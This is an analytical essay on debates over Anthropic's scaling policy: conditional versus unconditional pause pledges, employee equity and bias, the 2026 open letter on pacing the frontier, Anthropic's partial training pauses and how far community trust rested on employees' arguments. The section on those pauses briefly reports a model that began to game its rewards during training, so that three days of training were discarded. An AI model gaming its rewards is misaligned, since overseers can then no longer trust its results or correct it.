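Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic has one rival, which values a joint pause at 3, racing alone at 4 and racing against Anthropic at 1. If Anthropic pledges "I pause if you do", the rival gets 3 by pausing and 1 by racing, so it pauses. If Anthropic instead pledges "I pause whatever you do", the rival still gets 3 by pausing but now gets 4 by racing, so it races. The table also shows what happens when one of the rival's values changes.

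| Rival | Joint pause | Racing alone | Joint racing | "I pause if you do" | "I pause whatever you do" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted by an open field | 3 | 4 | 1 | It pauses | It races |
| Afraid of the technology even when alone | 3 | 2 | 1 | It pauses | It pauses |
| Happy to race in any case | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | It races | It races |

Karnofsky claims that some companies would treat a lone pause as an opening. If he is right, that is a good argument against an unconditional promise to pause, but not against a promise to pause if competitors do too, which would stop a rival tempted by that opening. To reject both promises, he has to believe that at least one serious competitor would rather race against Anthropic than pause along with it. He comes close to saying so when he writes that today's situation does not fit the "prisoner's dilemma", the standard model of two parties who would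 both gain by cooperating but are each tempted to cheat. Carlsmith is more direct, writing that some participants profess beliefs and intentions that suggest they would "charge ahead regardless of what anyone else does".

The critics are therefore right about any company that races mainly because it fears being left behind. But the real race has more than two competitors, and a single one that is happy to race could break a truce among the rest. A conditional pledge to pause also works only if rivals believe it and each side can see whether the other has stopped. Karnofsky says he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible. That amounts to an intention to pause if others do, but the RSP commits Anthropic to only a narrow version of it.

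RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), defended Anthropic's position with different numbers. If you think things have about an 80% chance of going well if you build the technology quickly, and a 60% chance if somebody else does, then stopping alone is a bad bet, even though a 20% risk of disaster is appalling. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the others would go just as fast without you. If Anthropic's presence makes them hurry, as Mowshowitz believes, the 60% should be higher, though nobody in the debate has a good estimate of how much.

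### Why join a company you think might end the world?

Carlsmith concedes a lot to critics in explaining why he joined Anthropic. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead a team investigating the risks of advanced AI. He left to help write the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave, a job he thought he was especially suited to. He also wanted to see firsthand the pressures he had been writing about.

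He judged Anthropic to be good for the world on balance, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. Frontier companies can do some useful things better than others can, such as research on the strongest models, demonstrations of alarming behavior, and credible advocacy for regulation or a pause. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things, and that their benefits outweighed its part in speeding up the race. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he warned that a fair comparison must include what its employees would otherwise be doing, and he admitted that the company was already absorbing much of the field's talent.

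He didn't think his choice depended on that judgment. A person can do good inside a harmful organization, and he believed some people he knew were doing so at companies much worse than Anthropic. Some people say that those who care about safety should concentrate on restraining the companies from outside. He replied that any pause has to be used for something, and that insiders can also promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger.

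He put the probability that this technology destroys humanity's future in the double digits, and thought Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing or contributing to that outcome. He thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The best plan he knew of was to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem while people struggled to check their work. He did not think the medical, economic and other benefits justified the risk. He thought the only viable excuse for trying was that somebody else might do it anyway. He wrote that in a wiser world, nobody would allow any company, including Anthropic, to try with current knowledge.

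Carlsmith still did not want Anthropic to shut down alone, though he thought a time might come when it should leave the race and turn to advocacy or published safety research. He wished he were more confident that it would. Elsewhere in the post, he wrote that he was wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on it doing good things at crippling cost to its business. This weakens his own argument, because much of what he hoped for from the company, including raising the alarm at the right time and supporting the right kind of pause, could be very expensive. His case is much stronger for research and for his own job, which cost Anthropic comparatively little.

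### Does equity bias employees?

One reader asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable accepting shares in Anthropic. The reader argued that someone who evaluates Claude's character should take the basic precaution of not standing to lose a fortune if the evaluation suggests that further training is unsafe. Carlsmith had admitted in the post to "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value.

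Another Anthropic employee said they had considered irrevocably giving away all their equity, mostly so that outsiders could see that at least one employee was not biased by it, but had decided against it. They had already pledged half to charity. They could not remember ever thinking about their shares while arguing inside Anthropic for something that would cost the company money. They thought colleagues and friends were a bigger source of bias, and that merely living in Berkeley or San Francisco probably affected people's views ten times as much as equity did.

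Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so failing to notice a bias is poor evidence that they don't have one. The employee agreed that this was a risk.

The employee also argued that a person who gave up their own shares would keep about 99% of their altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed, because colleagues hold vastly more equity and want to give it to similar causes. The employee meant this as reassurance about individual holdings, but it is also a reason to worry about the staff as a group. If the causes they care about most stand to receive a fortune when the company does well, a sincere altruist has as much motive as a greedy person to believe that Anthropic should keep going, and may be less suspicious of that motive. The sums have since become very large, with Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 raising $81 billion, according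 to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

None of this shows that the arguments about racing are wrong. Carlsmith published many of his views on AI risk before he had any stake in Anthropic, and his post makes many admissions that are unfavorable to the company. The bias would matter most in a close decision about whether a particular model is too dangerous to train, where outsiders can't easily check the reasoning.

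### Why did staff ask the government for help?

By the summer of 2026, many employees were saying publicly that the companies could not solve the problem of the race alone. On 28 July, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,134 signatures, as Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The total later reached 1,171. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

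The signatories included Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI. They asked for the ability to arrange a slowdown, not for a pause itself, which suits people who think a conditional promise could work but that nobody can yet verify one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing such arrangements themselves before the government got involved.

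On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In response, Hubinger, who by then led Anthropic's alignment science work, put the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade and said that there was no plan yet for superintelligence, though he considered current models low-risk. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, covered the resignation and Hubinger's estimate in its newsletter that month.

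As in 2023, Hubinger was betting that the next model would not be the fatal one. His position is coherent if he can tell when that stops being true and if Anthropic will act on it. A reader who doubts either condition can accept his estimate and still side with Coxon.

In his October essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded employees to quit. Carlsmith had argued the opposite a year earlier, reasoning that insiders can push a company toward restraint. Whether that is a good reason to stay depends on how much restraint they can get when it puts the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic provided some evidence on this in 2026.

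### What did Anthropic's own pauses show?

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a narrower training pause in the summer of 2026 than Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Anthropic says it paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal tests too. It also paused "higher-risk RL environments" for several weeks. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, and an environment is a setting where it practices. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review. Anthropic did not report stopping pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

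Anthropic also said it had slowed down before the incidents. In February it threw away three days of training on one model, which had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. That spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features.

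So a frontier company can slow parts of its work without waiting for its rivals. But each of these measures was partial, and Anthropic could expect to finish the repairs in weeks. OpenAI had stopped some of its training for two weeks that summer, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, so Anthropic wasn't clearly putting itself at a disadvantage. Neither company came near the years-long pause that Karnofsky feared. He had predicted that no company would slow down significantly because of a policy like the RSP, and Anthropic didn't attribute any of these steps to such a policy.

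The six-week delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is a better test, because it affected pretraining and did not follow a recent accident at Anthropic. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic gave up a good part of a typical lead without any competitor promising to do the same.

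One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had given up anything by pausing, since it might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to use its computing power for later stages of training anyway. Another thought that a fake pause announced so publicly would provoke a whistleblower. Outsiders cannot easily tell, which is a good argument for the one step that Amodei had committed Anthropic to taking alone. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. He said that the other steps, common limits among companies in democracies and then agreements with authoritarian governments, needed coordination.

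In the same essay, Amodei defended Anthropic's earlier refusal to slow down. A pause in 2023 "made little sense", he wrote, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument about 2023 is reasonable on what researchers could have learned from the models, but it leaves out that a pause could also have given governments time to prepare. Hubinger, unlike Amodei, already favored a pause in 2023.

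Karpf objected that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while running the leading company and preparing to sell its shares, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A coordinated slowdown would tend to keep companies in their current order, and Amodei presented it partly as a way to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a reason for someone other than the leading company to set the terms, though it doesn't make a slowdown a bad idea. Ortutay reports that by November Amodei was asking for laws that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. This is close to the promise Anthropic had removed from its policy nine months earlier. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it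 came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

The companies have also begun to discuss what a common limit would be based on. In November Pachocki proposed that each company adopt the same limits and commit not to cross one until it had reached a given milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. He suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which falls as models improve. He published OpenAI's figures, and Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan also said he was eager to work on shared measures.

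Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, through which models learn much of how to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within a limit on loss while making its models considerably more dangerous. Still, the exchange is some evidence that not every rival would race regardless of what Anthropic did. OpenAI made the first offer, and both companies disclosed data they normally keep private, though neither has yet held back a model because the other agreed to.

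## Did these defenses shape the community's trust in Anthropic or only reflect it?

People who worry about AI catastrophe were backing Anthropic before its employees began defending it online. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, invested in 2021, as did Dustin Moskovitz. Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, put in $500 million about a year later. Anthropic didn't publish the RSP, and Hubinger didn't defend it, until the autumn of 2023. The defenses can't have created the original trust, though they may have prolonged it or won over people who arrived later.

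There are three plausible explanations, and each may be true of different people.

| What may have happened | What you would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Employees persuaded people | People with no ties to Anthropic change their plans after hearing the arguments, and lose trust when the company drops a promise the arguments relied on |
| Employees voiced a trust that already existed | Trust comes before the arguments and survives when one argument replaces another |
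| Friendships, funders and careers produced both | Trust depends more on whom people know and work with than on what they have read |

Most of the evidence is recollection or guesswork by people with something at stake. It suggests that personal ties did more than argument to make people trust Anthropic, and that the arguments mattered most to people who couldn't check them.

### What employees said in private

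The best evidence that these defenses shaped trust is Habryka's account, in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, of employees' repeated assurances that the RSP was binding. He says he had been pressing them on whether Anthropic had broken an earlier promise not to push the frontier. They answered that, whatever vague things people remembered about the frontier, the RSP was an explicit commitment and he should hold the company to it.

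They told Habryka to defer to Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, and accept that the company was on track to protect itself against state-backed hackers. Some said Habryka must be bad at thinking about security because he lacked credentials in the field.

Habryka didn't accept it, but he said others did, including leaders in effective altruism and safety researchers. Another commenter had discussed this kind of security with funders and policy people about a year earlier, and had never heard anyone give the RSP as a reason to pursue it. Habryka replied that he meant people outside computer security and doubted the RSP had misled many specialists. Deference would produce that pattern, but he did not identify the people who had changed their plans.

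Mowshowitz quotes a similar account from Ruben Bloom, who has worked with Habryka on LessWrong. Bloom says that in 2022, Anthropic employees justified their jobs to him by saying the company was committed to not pushing the frontier, and that they later pointed to the RSP instead. His account supports Habryka's, but it also suggests that the employees' own confidence did not come from these arguments, since it outlasted the first reason they gave.

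Such recollections can be wrong. Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, published what looked like a quotation from an employee about staying near the front of the race. He removed it and apologized after learning that it was someone else's summary of a conversation. Another person remembered an employee saying that Anthropic meant to stay 18 or 24 months behind the frontier, but the employee later denied it. Readers of Mowshowitz's post on LessWrong had a related argument about what a prominent skeptic had believed years earlier. One thought that two or three people's memories would be quite good evidence, while another warned of hindsight bias and selective reporting.

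Habryka's account has more support than most, because Hubinger's written comments from 2023 have the confident tone he describes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another Anthropic employee, marked his agreement with one of them. This evidence makes it credible that staff talked this way in private, but it does not show how many people believed them.

Karnofsky made much the same point when he asked who had promised what, and who had relied on it. He said he had mostly seen people cite Hubinger's comment and couldn't recall seeing such promises himself, though he had been at Anthropic for only about a year. Mowshowitz says he too had the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier, but he doesn't describe any of the decisions he says people based on it. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Karnofsky was defending his own rewrite and has a stake in the company, while Habryka had opposed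 relying on RSPs and looks wiser if they misled people.

Habryka also thinks the RSP gave employees "social license to work at Anthropic" and got critics to leave them alone. That could help the company hire without making anyone trust it more. A researcher's friends might stop objecting to a job offer, for example, while still thinking the company is dangerous.

### Where the talent and money went

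Habryka argues that around 2023 the AI safety community had to choose between asking governments to slow AI down directly and asking companies and governments for conditional commitments. His impression is that around 60% of the community's talent and funding went into conditional commitments and the capability evaluations needed to trigger them, but he cites no survey or hiring records.

Karnofsky disagreed, saying that evaluations had been popular before anyone proposed if-then commitments and had attracted more resources at almost every point since. He also thought most people in AI safety worked on neither. Another commenter said that METR and Apollo, the two testing organizations Habryka had named, had moved away from that strategy at least a year earlier.

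Beth Barnes, METR's founder, objected that her organization had not absorbed much of the community's experienced technical talent. She said only two or three current employees had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. A commenter replied with a list of 14 longtime members of the AI safety world on METR's staff, including Barnes. Barnes went through the names and explained that many had come from grantmaking, policy or university, but she conceded that she had overstated her original claim.

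She then named, from memory, 30 people at Anthropic with experience in safety research, and guessed that she had about two wrong. Barnes had a reason to make METR look small by comparison, but readers can check the names, which makes her list better evidence than anyone's percentages. The list suggests that Anthropic hired far more experienced safety researchers than METR did, but it doesn't show that employees' arguments drew them there. Twenty-one of the 30 had worked on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and at least three, including Kaplan, helped found Anthropic, so a blog post written two years later can't have been their reason for joining.

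Habryka had also claimed that most safety work at Anthropic in 2024 and 2025 was oriented around the RSP, and that almost half of the field's safety talent worked there. Karnofsky said this did not sound "remotely right", because the RSP had helped organize a lot of work that made sense without it. Habryka agreed that he had overstated the proportions, and said the RSP was probably responsible for about 15–20% of the work at Anthropic.

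The lower figure is hard to reconcile with Habryka's 60%. If half the field works at Anthropic and the RSP accounts for at most 20% of what they do, that is at most 10% of the field's work. To reach 60%, everyone outside Anthropic would also have to be working on conditional commitments. Habryka may have meant to exclude the AI companies, or may have been thinking mainly of funding, but 60% looks too high as an estimate of talent across the whole field, given his own numbers.

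Even an accurate figure would not measure how much Anthropic's employees contributed to the shift. Karnofsky and METR were promoting conditional commitments in 2023, before he joined the company, and some people presumably found the idea convincing without Anthropic's help.

### Did public support match private belief?

The defenses may also have made the community look more trusting than it was. In 2023 Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author called Gabe were trying to persuade politicians and others to stop the development of human-level AI. They complained that many people in AI safety privately thought a saner world would stop, but endorsed RSPs much more loudly. They called this lying, even when nobody had stated a falsehood. As a result, they said, people often told them that they were in the minority and that most of the community accepted continued scaling.

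The post ended with a score of −5 on the EA Forum. One commenter replied that someone who prefers a $20 minimum wage but thinks it is out of reach can campaign for $15 without being dishonest, as long as they don't hide their preference. Another asked whether most people at the AI companies and their main funder believed what Leahy and Gabe attributed to them, and suggested that people might not be calling for a halt simply because they didn't want one.

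The charge of concealment is unfair to Hubinger and Karnofsky, who had both said in public that they favored a pause. But Hubinger said so most plainly in a comment, under a post whose title called RSPs the right kind of pause. A politician who heard only that safety researchers supported RSPs could easily miss his preference. If Leahy and Gabe's account of their meetings is right, the defenses influenced outsiders by suggesting a consensus, whether or not they changed anyone's mind within the community. But the account comes from two campaigners whose proposal was losing, and they didn't name their sources.

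### Did people simply defer?

Many readers were clearly not persuaded. Hubinger's and Karnofsky's posts both drew detailed objections, and critics wrote long posts of their own. In 2025 Remmelt Ellen, an organizer of the research program AI Safety Camp, argued that Anthropic's founders had sped up the AI race, first by scaling up language models at OpenAI and then by competing with it. He called his post a countercase, not a balanced analysis, and he believes that nobody can keep human-level AI safe for long. The post scored 79 on the EA Forum, where the only reader who commented in detail suggested another criticism, which Ellen added.

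The gap between that score and Conjecture's −5 is weak evidence that the community had become more critical of Anthropic. People vote on tone as well as substance, and Leahy and Gabe had accused many of their readers of lying.

In a post published that November, Samin accused Anthropic's leaders of misleading people about the frontier, quietly weakening the RSP and lobbying against useful regulation. He asked employees to decide in advance what evidence would make them leave. He said he hoped to reduce trust in Amodei and in Jack Clark, another co-founder.

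Hatfield-Dodds answered that he was tired of such threads. He said that working at Anthropic, even outside safety, was a great way to contribute to AI safety, and that he had a lot of private information to the contrary. He added that some of Samin's sources had lied about the company before, and that he had written down what would make him resign. One reader replied that without details, comments like this were little more than a request to defer to his judgment. The reader thought the request was fine but wished he would make it openly. Hatfield-Dodds may well have been unable to share what he knew, but in that case his reply could reassure only people who already trusted him.

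Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that there was evidence of "various shady things" at Anthropic, but thought Samin was trying to lower trust instead of working out what was going on. He advised people to treat the post as a collection of links and mostly ignore the commentary. Ngo disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, so he had no obvious financial reason to protect Anthropic. Another commenter thought many employees believed their leaders too readily, but found this understandable because people with demanding jobs have little time to second-guess the company on something like a state bill.

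Hubinger had asked LessWrong what Anthropic should do differently, as part of his job looking for safety mistakes at the company. He promised to read every answer but warned that he probably wouldn't reply to any, to avoid revealing anything private. People told him, among other things, that Anthropic should call on governments to stop the race, prepare a detailed plan for a pause and give outside testers more access. One person doubted that his team would ever challenge the beliefs behind Anthropic's strategy. His request is good evidence that he wanted criticism, but we can't tell from it whether the answers changed anything.

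The play-money prediction market that Habryka and Hubinger set up is a rare measure of confidence in the RSP. Even early on, traders thought a pause unlikely, and Mowshowitz reported the chance at about 0% by April 2026. Traders never seem to have had much faith that the policy would stop Anthropic, though they may instead have expected the company to have its safeguards ready in time. People who bet play money on AI policy are also probably more skeptical than most.

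### Friends, funders and careers

The connections between Anthropic and the people who judged it are easier to document than anyone's reasons for trusting it. Moskovitz was the main funder of Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky and Carlsmith worked before they joined Anthropic. According to Ellen, Karnofsky had advised Moskovitz to invest in the company. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and one of the best-known supporters of RSPs, was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust when he argued for RSPs in 2023. Some of the most respected people vouching for the company or its policy therefore already had ties to it, though this doesn't make their arguments insincere.

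Such ties are also part of why Anthropic may struggle to find outside reviewers. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Those nonprofits would have a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic's staff whatever they thought of their arguments. One person who answered Hubinger's request also worried that Anthropic had hired so much of the field's talent that it was bound to influence how researchers thought, even if everyone involved was trying to be honest.

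Career advice also encouraged trust in Anthropic. Ellen complained that 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good through their work, was still recommending jobs at Anthropic in 2025, though a reader pointed out that its job board listed only roles with some connection to safety. A young researcher could follow that advice, make friends at Anthropic and come to trust the company without reading Hubinger's post.

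When Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, anyone who trusted the company because of that promise had a reason to stop. Some did revise their views, including a commenter who told Habryka that his view of RSPs had "aged better than mine" and planned to write about why. Mowshowitz said that Anthropic now offered only statements of intent, and that people would have to decide whether they trusted its leaders' judgment. But Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, said that the company had misjudged how favorable politics would be by then, and argued that the new commitments still had "some heft". He remained confident in the company, as Bloom says other employees did after the loss of the earlier promise about the frontier. Surveys from before and after the change, or records of who turned down a job at Anthropic and why, would show whether people outside the company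 reacted the same way.
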